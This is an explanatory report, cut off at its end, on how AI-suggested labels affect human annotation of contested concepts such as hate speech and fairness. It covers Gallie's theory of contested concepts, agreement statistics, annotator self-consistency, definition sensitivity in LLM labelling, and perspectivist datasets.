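# Human-AI Co-Annotation of Contested Concepts and Its Effect on Oversight Quality

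## Contested concepts, annotation and AI help: the background

Annotation means assigning a category or score to an item, such as a social media post or a chatbot's answer, so that developers can train or test an AI system on the result. Annotators often have to apply words whose meaning competent people dispute, such as "hateful", "fair", "harmful" or "sexist". Increasingly, they do so while seeing an AI's output on the same item, which is called co-annotation. When a category has a settled meaning, an answer key can show whether the AI's help improved the annotator's judgement. A disputed category may have no such key, which makes it hard to tell whether the help improved the judgement or only changed it.

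An Instagram user in Sweden published a recording of a woman describing a violent relationship. The caption said that "men murder, rape and abuse women", and that this happens "all the time, every day". It also gave a helpline number and mentioned the International Day for the Elimination of Violence against Women. Meta, which owns Instagram, prohibits "unqualified" statements that attribute violent or sexual crime to all or most members of a protected group, such as men or women, but permits "qualified" ones. A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, flagged the post as possible hate speech. Two reviewers then examined it a total of seven times, at different levels of review and appeal, and found a violation every time. Meta reversed the decision only after the Oversight Board, the independent body that hears appeals against its moderation, took up the case. The Board's members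 disagreed about the caption (Oversight Board, 2023). Most read it as a statement about the men who commit such violence, but some thought it was clearly unqualified and therefore a violation.

An annotator might see the caption beside a panel with a suggested label, "hateful", and an explanation that the caption attributes violent crimes to men as a group, without a limiting word such as "some". The annotator had been leaning towards "not hateful" because of the helpline number. Both the explanation and the annotator's reason are accurate as far as they go. The annotator clicks "hateful". Nobody can tell from the recorded label whether the explanation helped the annotator understand the rule better or just got them to drop a sound objection.

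Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, had 124 people classify news articles as left, centre or right and report their confidence, then showed them GPT-4's label and reasons and let them answer again. Confidence rose whether or not GPT-4's label matched the publisher's recorded political leaning. Annotators also tend to like the help. *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (2025), a case study on posts about vaccination, reports that all of its annotators found the language model's labels and explanations extremely helpful and that the help made the work less tiring. Confidence and comfort are useful, but annotators can have both and still be wrong.

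### How teams make and use labels

Before annotators can label anything, someone has to decide what the category covers. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) argues that annotation is a form of measurement, drawing on a review of 132 publications on annotation quality and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. A team defines the concept explicitly, turns the definition into an instrument (usually written guidelines with examples), applies the instrument to the items, and should then check whether the results are consistent and correct. *Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how domain experts and developers usually settle what the categories mean and pass the definitions to annotators, who seldom get a chance to question them.

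*HateDay* (2024), which built a dataset of tweets from a single day, recruited 36 annotators, three for each language or country, and told them to strictly follow extensive guidelines on what counts as hate speech. Each annotator practised on 100 posts, then continued until agreement within the group reached a set threshold. Each then labelled 20,000 tweets, and a majority vote of the three decided each tweet's final label.

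The vote leaves one label per item. Developers train a model to match these labels and test it by counting how often its outputs match the labels on items held back from training. The majority's answer serves as the "ground truth" in both cases. For chatbots, the label is often a score or a choice between two answers, and developers use it to train a reward model, which scores the chatbot's outputs during training.

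The rule for combining annotators' judgements can greatly change how much of a dataset is labelled hate speech. In *BiaSWE* (2025), between two and four experts labelled each of 450 Swedish posts. All of a post's experts saw hate speech in 172 cases, and at least one did in 288, so hate speech makes up 38 per cent of the collection if the experts must be unanimous and 64 per cent if one is enough. For *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023), Lee, Jung and colleagues gave annotators in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States the same 1,580 English posts, definition and examples, and took a majority vote of five people in each country. The five national majorities agreed on only 56.2 per cent of the posts. Singapore and South Africa differed on 26 per cent, so models trained separately on their labels would be taught different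 answers for those posts. Lee and colleagues trace most of the differences to divergent readings of sarcasm and to personal bias on divisive topics, so not all of the disagreement is about what hate speech is.

Annotation has traditionally been based on the assumption that each item has a single true label, so disagreement is noise. *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) contrasts this with a growing body of work that treats disagreement as possible evidence of different but meaningful interpretations. One response, perspectivism, is to keep differing judgements in the data where they are legitimate. Whether they are legitimate depends partly on the concept, and the standard account of concepts that generate lasting disagreement is seventy years old.

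### Gallie's essentially contested concepts

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the British philosopher Gallie (1956) starts with two disputes about a picture. In the first, one person calls it an oil painting and another insists that the artist used tempera. They agree on what the words mean but disagree about which paint was used. In the second, they argue over whether the picture is a work of art. Here they may agree about everything on the canvas and still disagree about how to use the term. Gallie held that using some concepts properly, including that of a work of art, inevitably involves endless dispute about their proper use. Respectable arguments and evidence sustain these disputes, although no argument resolves them.

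He set out seven conditions. The first five define such a concept.

1. It is appraisive: to apply it is to credit someone or something with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement is internally complex, although its worth belongs to it as a whole.
3. People can describe that worth in rival ways, ranking the parts differently, without absurdity.
4. The achievement is "open": it can change considerably with circumstances, in ways that nobody can prescribe or predict.
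5. Each party knows that others contest its use of the concept, and has at least some appreciation of the criteria they go by.
6. The concept derives from an original exemplar whose authority all the parties acknowledge.
7. It is plausible that continued competition between the parties sustains or develops the exemplar's achievement as well as anything could.

Gallie's illustration is an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. There are no points or judges, and the champions are whichever team plays best. One team concentrates on speed, another on direction, another on swerve or spin, and each team's supporters sincerely call their own team "the champions". Gallie then turned to democracy. Some people take it to mean above all the power of citizens to choose and remove governments, others equal access to political office, and others continuous participation in public life. A society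 can do well on one of these and badly on another, and people who rank the three differently will then disagree about how democratic it is.

Hate speech fits the list imperfectly, because the term condemns where Gallie's concepts praise, and it has no obvious shared exemplar. Fairness comes closer, since social justice was one of Gallie's own examples, though he conceded that none of his examples met all seven conditions exactly. A looser definition is enough for most purposes in annotation. On this definition, a concept is contested if competent people dispute its proper use for reasons that more facts would not settle. This excludes many disagreements. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the case of a post containing a reclaimed slur, a term of abuse that its targets have adopted for themselves. Whether the post is hate speech depends on who wrote it, so annotators who disagree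 about the post may agree once they know the author.

A dispute inside Facebook, now Meta, shows the other kind. At a policy forum, Facebook (2019) considered whether its hate speech rules should go on treating gender like other protected characteristics. Moderators had to remove "men are trash" as dehumanising speech, but one of the alternatives would have allowed it. Some of the outside experts the company consulted supported the existing rule, some wanted more protection for women than for men, and some wanted less protection overall. Part of the disagreement was empirical. Many women's groups backed the existing rule because they expected distinct protections for women to cause a backlash. But even a perfect forecast would not have settled whether the purpose of a hate speech rule is to forbid contempt for any group or to protect groups with less power.

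### One concept, several conceptions

Philosophers often say that the parties in such a situation share a concept but hold different conceptions of it, where a conception is a particular way of interpreting the concept in detail. The distinction owes most to the political philosopher John Rawls. According to *Re-engineering contested concepts* (Brun, 2022), Rawls's concept of justice requires that institutions make no arbitrary distinctions between people when assigning basic rights and duties, and that their rules strike a proper balance between competing claims. The concept leaves open which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper, so a conception of justice has to specify them.

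Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka (2026), in *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction*, compare six conceptions of justice by asking of each who can claim something, on what basis, and what kind of good it is. They apply these questions to COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to reoffend. Under the conception they label capitalist, which treats whatever distribution free exchange produces as just, a system used for the same decisions would put a price on liberty, much as bail does. Under a socialist conception, it would start from the needs that detention interrupts, such as keeping a job or a home. An annotator who has to mark a recommendation "fair" or "unfair" must adopt some conception of justice, and will use their own if the guidelines don't specify one.

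Gallie raised an objection to his own account, which is that the rival supporters may be wrong to think the teams are playing the same game. On this view, one team is trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight, so "the champions" refers to two different achievements, and once someone separates them there is nothing left to contest. Many annotation labels could be split in the same way. If one annotator uses "hateful" for posts that express contempt and another uses it for posts likely to harm a vulnerable group, they might agree on both once each meaning has its own label.

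Gallie replies with his sixth condition. The teams contest the same championship if each developed its style by imitating and adapting the play of a common exemplar, which they all accept as the way to play the game. Because that play was complex, different admirers could reasonably weight different features of it. The seventh condition gives a reason to keep the shared word, since each team may play better because it has to win over the others' supporters. Gallie made this defence heavily conditional, and accepted that in some cases the facts rule it out and the disputants are confused.

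The distinction between concept and conception can also be used to reply that the parties are not talking past each other, since they share the core. Brun doubts that this reply often works. Sometimes the supposed core is only a broader category, under which people can still mean different things without noticing. In the debate over freedom, theorists dispute the core itself, even the formal structure of the concept. Brun thinks it is enough for the parties to share a starting point of ordinary usage and common commitments. From there they work towards different accounts by reflective equilibrium, the process of adjusting general principles and judgements about cases to each other until they fit. Agreement on clear cases can be part of that starting point.

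Brun's version has weaker requirements and suits annotation better, because a team can check whether its annotators agree on clear cases, whereas few teams could name an exemplar. Splitting the label is also a useful test. If the annotators then agree, they had been using the label in different senses. If they go on to argue about which of the two new labels should get a post removed, their disagreement was about more than a word. Facebook, for example, would still have had to decide which posts to remove, however many labels it split "hate speech" into.

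### Anchoring, automation bias and over-reliance

An AI's suggestion can influence an annotator for reasons that have little to do with its merits. Anchoring is the tendency to judge something closer to the first value seen. Someone who would have given the Swedish caption 3 out of 10 for hatefulness sees the AI's 8 and settles on 5. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it, as when an annotator sees the label "hateful" and stops reading before the helpline number. A researcher can look for either effect without knowing the right label, for instance by showing different people different suggestions and checking whether their scores move towards the suggestions they saw.

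Over-reliance means following AI help where one would have judged better without it, which presupposes a standard for what counts as better. If *u* is the label the annotator would give unaided, *a* the AI's suggestion, *f* the final label and *y* the correct one, then over-reliance is the case where *u* = *y*, *a* ≠ *y* and *f* = *a*. Without *y*, we know only that the annotator would have given one label, the AI suggested another, and the annotator adopted the AI's. With only two categories, every such switch is either a correction or an instance of over-reliance, and *y* alone determines which. If annotators followed the AI in switching twelve captions just like the Swedish one from "not hateful" to "hateful", all twelve switches would be over-reliance under the Oversight Board majority's reading and corrections under the dissenting members' reading.

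The reference label in Wang and colleagues' study described the publisher rather than the article, and a left-leaning newspaper can print a neutral report. A participant who followed GPT-4 away from the reference label may therefore have read the article correctly. Even without knowing the correct labels, researchers can measure uptake, which is how far labels move towards the AI's suggestion compared with an unassisted baseline. The baseline consists of labels for the same items from comparable annotators who saw no AI output.

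### Agreement and its limits

Lacking a key, most teams fall back on agreement, which is how often annotators give the same label. Raw percentages flatter, because two people who label at random will sometimes coincide. Cohen's kappa, a measure for two annotators, corrects for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed share of items on which the two agree, and Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Here are two imaginary annotators, A and B, with 100 posts:

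| | B: hateful | B: not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: hateful** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| **A: not hateful** | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 60 = 80 posts, so Po = 0.80. Each labels 30 per cent of the posts "hateful", so by chance both would choose "hateful" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the posts and "not hateful" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. That makes Pe = 0.58 and κ = 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52. Kappa depends on how common the category is. If the cells were 5, 10, 10 and 75, the two would still agree on 80 posts, but kappa would fall to about 0.22.

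Krippendorff's alpha (α) is 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used with any number of annotators, missing labels and ordered scales. For the table above, alpha is 0.53, practically the same as kappa. The practice rounds for *HateDay* used a threshold of 0.7. There is no consensus on which measure to use or what level of agreement is good enough. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 22 published measures, many of them mathematically equivalent.

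High agreement shows that annotators apply the labels alike, but they may all be wrong, since people can misread a concept in the same way or follow the same faulty instruction. Meta's two reviewers agreed seven times out of seven on a decision that the company later called an error. In the Oversight Board's view, Meta's guidelines had made the right answer almost impossible to reach. When annotators practise on a set of guidelines until alpha reaches 0.7, they have learned one conception, which may not be the right one. Several of the researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed knew that agreement does not imply correctness but pursued high agreement anyway, because outsiders expect to see it.

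AI help makes kappa even harder to interpret. Suppose A and B now see the same AI suggestion on every post, and both accept it on the 20 posts where they used to differ. Kappa rises from 0.52 to 1 whether the AI suggests "hateful" for all 20 or "not hateful" for all 20, but the share of the collection labelled hateful is 40 per cent in the first case and 20 per cent in the second.

### What "oversight quality" can mean

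Annotation is a modest form of supervision, and supervision gets harder as tasks become more complex. Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided, such as checking a large program or a long legal analysis. Most of these methods give the human judge some help from AI. One model may point out flaws in another's work, or models may argue before the judge, as in debate and consultancy. Researchers often test these methods on questions whose answers they know and the judge does not, so they can measure how often the judge is right. Co-annotation is a small-scale version of the same arrangement, in which a person with limited time sees an AI's output before deciding how to label an item.

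Oversight quality can mean accuracy against a known answer, measured by counting right answers. It can also mean faithfulness to what the overseers would judge on reflection, given enough time, the relevant facts and the best rival arguments. In arithmetic the two are nearly the same, because anyone who reflects on a sum wants the correct total and will accept a correction.

When a concept is contested, accuracy can rise while faithfulness falls. Suppose ten annotators each label 100 borderline captions. Six hold the conception behind the answer key, and four hold a different one that no amount of reflection would change. Without help, all ten label as they think right, so their labels are 100 per cent faithful and 60 per cent accurate. If they then work with an AI trained on the key, and the four give way to it out of weariness, accuracy rises to 100 per cent and faithfulness falls to 60,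 but a team that measured only accuracy would see just the improvement.

In much commercial work, annotators are there to apply the employer's rule rather than their own conceptions, so accuracy against the rule is the thing to measure. But the people who wrote the rule also had to choose a conception, and applying the rule to borderline cases still takes judgment. The members of the Oversight Board had Meta's policy, its internal definitions and ample time, and they still disagreed over the word "unqualified".

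Faithfulness is hard to assess because nobody can observe what a person would think on reflection, and an AI's explanation may be part of what the person reflects on. Gallie discussed a similar case, in which a wavering supporter of one team sees a striking performance by another, or hears a shrewd remark about it, and changes sides. Gallie thought this change could be rational for that person, given what they already valued, even though other supporters feel the force of the same evidence and don't switch. An annotator's change of label may be rational in the same way if the AI's explanation drew attention to a neglected feature of the caption, but not if the annotator changed it because "hateful" was the first word on the screen. The dataset will contain the same label in both cases.

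## Finding out whether a disagreement is an error, an ambiguity or a dispute

Suppose two annotators disagree about a post until an AI suggests a label and both accept it. If one of them had skipped a line, the suggestion helped. If they disagreed about what counts as hate speech, it hid a dispute that the people building the dataset may need to know about. Agreement rises by the same amount in both cases, so a team should find out why its annotators disagree before showing them any AI output.

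### Five sources of disagreement

Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of annotation problems. The trial transcripts and terms of service in the table come from projects their interviewees described.

| Source | What is wrong | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator did not follow the instructions | A tired annotator judges a post's tone from keywords without reading it properly | Retrain annotators, give them feedback or remove unreliable ones |
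| Ambiguity | The instructions do not settle the case | Guidelines on gender stereotypes in trial transcripts do not say whether an exchange broken up by interruptions counts once or three times | Improve the instructions or redefine the categories |
| Impossibility | The item lacks the necessary information | Annotators must judge how clear a website's terms of service are from a copy without the bold type and font sizes | Process the data again or drop the item |
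| Subjectivity | The label depends on values, beliefs or assumptions | Annotators disagree about whether "men are trash" is hateful | Improve the instructions or redefine the categories |
| Identity | The label comes from the wrong kind of annotator | An AI answers a survey of human preferences | Remove that annotator's labels |

Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who treated all low agreement as error, rejected the work of large numbers of annotators and refused to pay them. That is unfair to the annotators, and if the instructions were unclear, the next group will have the same trouble.

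The effect of AI help also depends on the source of the disagreement. A suggested label can correct a slip caused by fatigue. But if the guidelines have a gap or a fact is missing, the AI fills in a guess, and the team may never learn that anything was missing. And if a project is meant to collect human opinions, an annotator who accepts the AI's suggestions without considering them is submitting the AI's answers as their own.

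The table lists better instructions as the remedy for both ambiguity and subjectivity. This is a little odd for subjectivity, because instructions don't change anyone's values. The remedy makes sense only if the project wants annotators to set their values aside and apply a rule, and some projects want annotators to use their own values.

### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish prescriptive from descriptive annotation in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In the prescriptive approach, annotators apply the guidelines' definition whether or not they agree with it, while in the descriptive approach they give their own judgment. A company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive labels, and a researcher studying what different people find hateful needs descriptive ones.

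Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts. The opinion group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The guidelines group used detailed instructions to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The short-definition group made the same decision with only a brief definition. Agreement, measured with Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators), was 0.20 in the opinion group, 0.78 in the guidelines group and 0.15 in the short-definition group.

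The short-definition group was supposed to apply a definition, but its members agreed with each other no more than people who were giving their own opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts their members disagreed about. A project that hands out a brief definition is therefore probably collecting opinions, even if its managers intend otherwise.

Prescriptive annotation requires someone to choose which belief the labels will encode, write it down in detail and train people to apply it. Disagreement then means that an annotator misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate, so agreement is a useful if noisy measure of quality. For descriptive annotation, the team has to decide whose opinions it wants and recruit enough of those people, which can mean dozens or hundreds for each item. One study that Röttger and colleagues cite had 641 annotators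 but covered only 15 posts. Reducing the answers to a majority vote would defeat the purpose of a descriptive project, and the team can't use agreement to check quality because a sincere difference of opinion looks the same as a careless click.

The choice also affects how AI suggestions can properly be used. A supervisor in a prescriptive project can check a suggestion against the guidelines. But in a descriptive project, which aims to learn what annotators think on their own, even a sensible suggestion can spoil the data if annotators move towards it.

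### Whose definition the AI applies

A suggested label also depends on a definition, which the annotator may never see. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, tested how much the definition matters. They had three language models, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, label the same texts repeatedly and changed only the definition in the prompt. For each of six concepts, they used four or five rival definitions from published codebooks and studies.

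Definition sensitivity is the share of texts that get different labels under two rival definitions, averaged over all pairs. Rewording a prompt can also change a model's answers, so Mamaev and colleagues paraphrased some definitions without changing the rules and measured the share of labels that changed, which they call the paraphrase floor. The table gives the range across the three models.

| Concept | Labels changed by a rival definition (%) | Labels changed by a paraphrase (%) |
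|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5–47.1 | 5.6–12.0 |
| Assassination | 40.3–53.7 | 11.7–15.2 |
| Terrorism | 22.1–41.1 | 10.9–13.9 |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9–30.4 | 7.6–11.8 |
| Fake news | 14.3–61.0 | 4.9–22.2 |
| Hate speech | 2.9–5.0 | 1.4–2.2 |

For every concept and every model, rival definitions changed between 1.8 and 7 times as many labels as paraphrases did. In one text, dozens of nurses picket a hospital at the start of a strike. All three models counted this as a protest under the 2021 definition of the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, but not under its 2024 definition, which leaves out strikes. In another, gunmen kill an army general outside his home. The models called this terrorism under one scholarly definition but not under another, in which the main victims of terrorism are generally civilians. Gemma labelled 9.1 per cent of the same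 3,249 texts as protests under the narrowest definition and 68.6 per cent under the broadest.

Some of these figures need careful interpretation. Mamaev and colleagues deliberately included borderline cases for protest, assassination and terrorism, which probably raises the figures for those concepts. The 61 per cent for fake news comes from Sonnet, which tended to give whole batches of texts the same label. The fake news texts were also single-sentence claims, without the facts about the news outlet that some of the definitions require. For hate speech, few of the posts were hateful under any definition. Sonnet labelled between 0.7 and 3.3 per cent of them as hate speech, so a disagreement over 2.9 per cent of the posts, though it looks small, is nearly as large as the category itself.

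The models could also answer that a text did not contain enough information. Gemma did so for 18.6 to 63.2 per cent of the protest texts, depending on the definition. One definition, for example, requires at least 50 participants, and news reports often don't give the size of a crowd. So whether an item can be labelled depends partly on the definition.

A suggested label reflects the conception of whoever chose the definition in the prompt, if the model follows that definition, but if the prompt says only "hateful", the label reflects whatever notion of hatefulness the model acquired in training. The label probably also reflects that notion when the prompt includes a definition but switching to a rival one changes hardly more labels than paraphrasing does. An annotator who defers to the suggestion adopts one of these conceptions, usually without knowing which. Before annotators see anything,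 a team can run the model under two or three rival definitions and note which items change labels. Suggestions are most likely to settle a dispute by accident on those items, although this test can only find disputes between definitions that someone has already written down.

### Settling disputes with tighter definitions

The obvious response to a disagreement is to write a better definition. Berlin and Swanda (2026), who need consistent labels for content moderation at Cisco AI Defense, make a strong case for this in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. They consider a short definition incomplete if two models read it and disagree about a conversation. They therefore give each category a "constitution", a long document with required elements, decision rules, notes on borderline cases and worked examples. The one for harassment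 has more than 300 lines. Several models label conversations under the constitution, an AI traces each disagreement to a passage and drafts an amendment, and a person accepts, changes or rejects it.

Berlin and Swanda had people and models label the same 392 conversations from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, using the same constitutions. The table gives the number of conversations per 1,000 on which three annotators, or three models, did not all agree about the user's intent.

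| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The difference for harassment is about two conversations out of 392, but the difference for non-violent crime is large. That category covers everything from copyright infringement to making drugs, and a paragraph isn't enough to specify which of these belong. On ordinary chatbot conversations, replacing a paragraph with a constitution reduced disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57, from 22.9 per 1,000 to 0.4. Much of the original disagreement was presumably ambiguity, which a clearer rule can remove without loss to anyone.

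A rule can end disagreement about labels without ending the dispute. When Berlin and Swanda's team merged its documents on harassment, it found that the documents contradicted each other on whether criticizing a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment. The team debated the question and wrote down a ruling. Someone who thinks the ruling is wrong now has an instruction to follow, but not necessarily a reason to change their mind. Another company could write an equally detailed constitution with the opposite ruling, and its annotators might agree with each other just as often.

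Berlin and Swanda's account of human mistakes has a similar problem. They examined 91 cases in which most of the annotators disagreed with most of the models. Some annotators had filed a conversation under a neighbouring category, which looks like an error. Others had flagged death threats with no identifiable target, although the constitution requires one. In a prescriptive project that is an error too, but some of these annotators may have thought that such threats are harassment and that the constitution is wrong, and we can't tell from the labels which of them did.

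Even with a 300-line document to follow, three leading models disagreed 191 times on the chatbot conversations. Berlin and Swanda checked a random sample of these cases by hand and found that most were ambiguous. Each model cited a different provision of the document, and a person could decide between them only by bringing in a prior view of how suspicious to be of the user. They hope to specify that view more precisely in future, which might work, but whoever writes the specification will be choosing how suspicious to be.

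People also settle on a conception when they work out a definition together. In *Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024), refining the definitions of concepts such as compassion and moral outrage raised alpha in pilot studies from 0.09–0.25 to 0.12–0.43. A small team of annotators then trained together and discussed hard cases every week. Their alpha averaged 0.248 higher than in comparable data from crowdworkers who had no such contact. One annotator recalled that the group had to devise more specific definitions as the work went on. "Compassion", for instance, can mean taking another person's perspective or sharing their feelings. None of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or right of centre, and a different group might have agreed equally well on other definitions.

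A platform still needs detailed rules because it has to decide which posts to remove. Röttger and colleagues also point out that outsiders can examine and challenge a belief once it is written down. But outsiders can do this only if the rules are published, and Berlin and Swanda keep their constitutions private because these contain detailed examples of harmful conversations. It would also help if teams marked which clauses only clarify the wording and which take a side in a dispute, because otherwise a later reader can't tell that there was one.

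### How often annotators contradict themselves

Two annotators can also disagree because one or both would have answered differently on another day. Researchers seldom check for this. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 language-processing papers and found only 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. In their experiment, 16 people labelled 50 items from each of four tasks, then labelled the same items again two weeks later. They gave the same label 74.2 per cent of the time. For offensive language, people agreed with themselves on 74.4 per cent of the posts and with each other on 68.3 per cent.

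A simple model shows how to interpret the last two figures. Suppose that one annotator calls a post offensive with probability *p* and another with probability *q*, each deciding afresh every time. On average, they contradict themselves with probability *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*), and they disagree with each other with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the first rate from the second leaves (*p* − *q*)², which depends only on how far apart their tendencies are. If both are undecided, at 0.5, the two rates are equal and the difference is zero. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.1, they contradict themselves 18 per cent of the time and disagree with each other 82 per cent of the time.

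For the offensive language task, the corresponding rates are 25.6 and 31.7 per cent. This leaves only 6.1 points for lasting differences between people, so most of the disagreement could have come from people who were unsure or inattentive. The experiment was small, and Abercrombie and colleagues had chosen items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so the proportion will differ elsewhere. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses a fuller statistical model to separate the difficulty of items from annotators' stable tendencies. In its case study, most of the disagreement was systematic, so each project has to measure the proportion for itself.

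Expertise doesn't guarantee consistency. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each with one of seven functions, such as "negotiation" or "return", then repeated the work between five weeks and ten months later. The divisions were fairly stable, with kappas from 0.47 to 0.73, but the kappas for the labels were only 0.17 to 0.29. The expert had designed the categories, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the inconsistency. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators applying a subjective label for annoying text gave the same label on 61 and 67 of 80 hidden repeats.

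AI models can be inconsistent too. When Mamaev and colleagues reran some of the protest and assassination texts with the same prompts, Sonnet changed 8.2 per cent of its labels. A model that never changed its labels might still be applying the same disputable conception every time.

Repeat labelling is useful, but it has to be combined with other checks to separate subjectivity from ambiguity. Abercrombie and colleagues had hoped it would be enough by itself. They reasoned that annotators who disagree with each other but are consistent with themselves probably have different perspectives, whereas if they are also inconsistent with themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult. To test this, two specialists classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their classifications did not match the pattern, and the specialists barely agreed with each other, with a kappa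 of 0.26 for offensive language.

### Testing one item

Suppose a post reads, "The housing minister shouldn't be able to eat out in this town without someone shouting at her." Ana labels it harassment and Ben does not. Neither has seen an AI suggestion, and neither chose the available option "cannot tell from the post", which Harvey and colleagues recommend for detecting impossible items.

1. Ask again later. After two weeks or so, the team puts the post among others and asks both annotators to label it again. If Ana changes her label, she may not have had a firm view to begin with. One repeat is weak evidence, though. If both had been guessing at random, there would still be a one in four chance that both would repeat their original labels, so the team should use several repeats or several similar posts.

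2. Clarify the rule. The guidelines didn't mention politicians, so the team adds that harassment includes urging others to confront a particular person, even a public official. Ben now chooses "harassment". He may have misunderstood the rule before, or he may be obeying a rule that he thinks is wrong. The team should therefore ask him both whether the rule covers the post and whether it ought to. If he says yes to both, the problem was ambiguity. If he says that the rule covers the post but shouldn't, the dispute has survived even though the labels now match.

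3. Ask for reasons. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, in *VariErr NLI*, use a two-round procedure for a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators first explain their labels and then judge whether the explanations are valid. If Ben's reason was that the post doesn't single anyone out, he can see from Ana's reply that it singles out the housing minister, and he should withdraw the reason as an error. But perhaps Ana writes that the post encourages people to pursue someone in her private life, and Ben writes that shouting at ministers is a normal form of protest. If each accepts that the other has a point and still gives it less weight, they have a dispute of the kind Gallie described.

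Some evidence suggests that a review of this kind can sort disagreements. For *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) examined apparent disagreements between annotators of Reddit comments and found that these often reflected defensible alternative interpretations rather than noise. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) ask annotators for more than a brief reason. Annotators have to write out the unstated premise of a tweet's argument so that the conclusion follows logically. Others can then check whether a reconstruction is complete, although two complete reconstructions may still reflect different readings.

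A review can also produce agreement that has little to do with the merits. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.678, more strongly than either annotator's new scores correlated with their own earlier ones. Part of this may be a statistical effect, because the sample included texts on which they had differed widely, and extreme differences tend to shrink on a second measurement. When people discuss a disagreement, they may also give in to whoever is most confident. Ana and Ben should therefore write down their reasons separately, before they talk and before an AI offers either of them an explanation.

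A team can't do all this for every post, but it can test a random sample of its disagreements to estimate how many are disputes. If nearly all of them are mistakes, AI-suggested labels are reasonable to try. If a third are disputes, an AI that got all the annotators to agree would erase those disputes along with the mistakes.

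## Keeping each annotator's judgement in the data

Taking a majority vote discards the minority's labels, whether they reflect a real dispute or a mistake. A team that has found disputes among its annotators can instead keep every annotator's label, along with a code identifying who gave it. Researchers call these disaggregated labels. They are easy to store, but developers then have to train and test a model on items that may have no single right answer.

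### How disagreement became information

An early argument for keeping each annotator's label came from work on medical texts. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked online workers how two terms in a sentence were related. One sentence linked gadolinium agents, given to patients with kidney failure, to the disease nephrogenic systemic fibrosis. Some workers chose "cause" and others "side effect". Both readings are reasonable, and most experts couldn't tell which one the sentence expressed. Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement is informative because it can mean that a sentence is vague, that two categories overlap or that a worker is careless.

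The crowd truth method gives each sentence to about 15 people and adds up their choices. For one sentence, all 13 choices fell on "symptom", while for another the choices were spread over eight options. In the experiments, the overall pattern stabilised at about 15 workers per sentence. The method also flags workers who regularly disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with anyone else. This catches people who click at random, but it could also catch someone with a sincere and unusual view, since a view held by one person in 15 will often be held by only one worker in a group that size.

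Aroyo and Welty went further and claimed that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" and closely tied to consensus. But whether gadolinium causes fibrosis doesn't depend on how many workers think so. Their experiments require only the weaker claim that some labelling questions have more than one defensible answer. Plank (2022) takes roughly this position in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" suggests that the competing views can't all hold, and distinguishes both from errors such as lapses of attention.

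In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) turned these ideas into a programme called data perspectivism. In weak perspectivism, a team collects many judgements of each item but may still reduce them to one label. For example, it may recruit at least 12 annotators and keep only the items with a statistically significant majority. With 12 annotators, the usual 5 per cent threshold requires a split of at least 10 to 2. In strong perspectivism, developers keep all the labels in the data when they train and test the model.

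The choice between weak and strong perspectivism should depend on the task. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (Sirotkina, 2026) associates weak perspectivism with questions that have a correct answer and strong perspectivism with evaluative questions that have several valid ones. Reducing evaluative judgements to one label favours the largest group of annotators. Keeping every judgement on a factual question may lead a model to treat mistakes as perspectives. A hate speech project can run both risks, because some disagreements are between valid judgements and others come from mistakes.

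### What the dataset should record

Individual labels are of limited use without some account of how annotators reached them. Most of the items in this table appear in the recommendations of Plank or of Basile and colleagues, but neither list includes AI help.

| What to record | What it is for |
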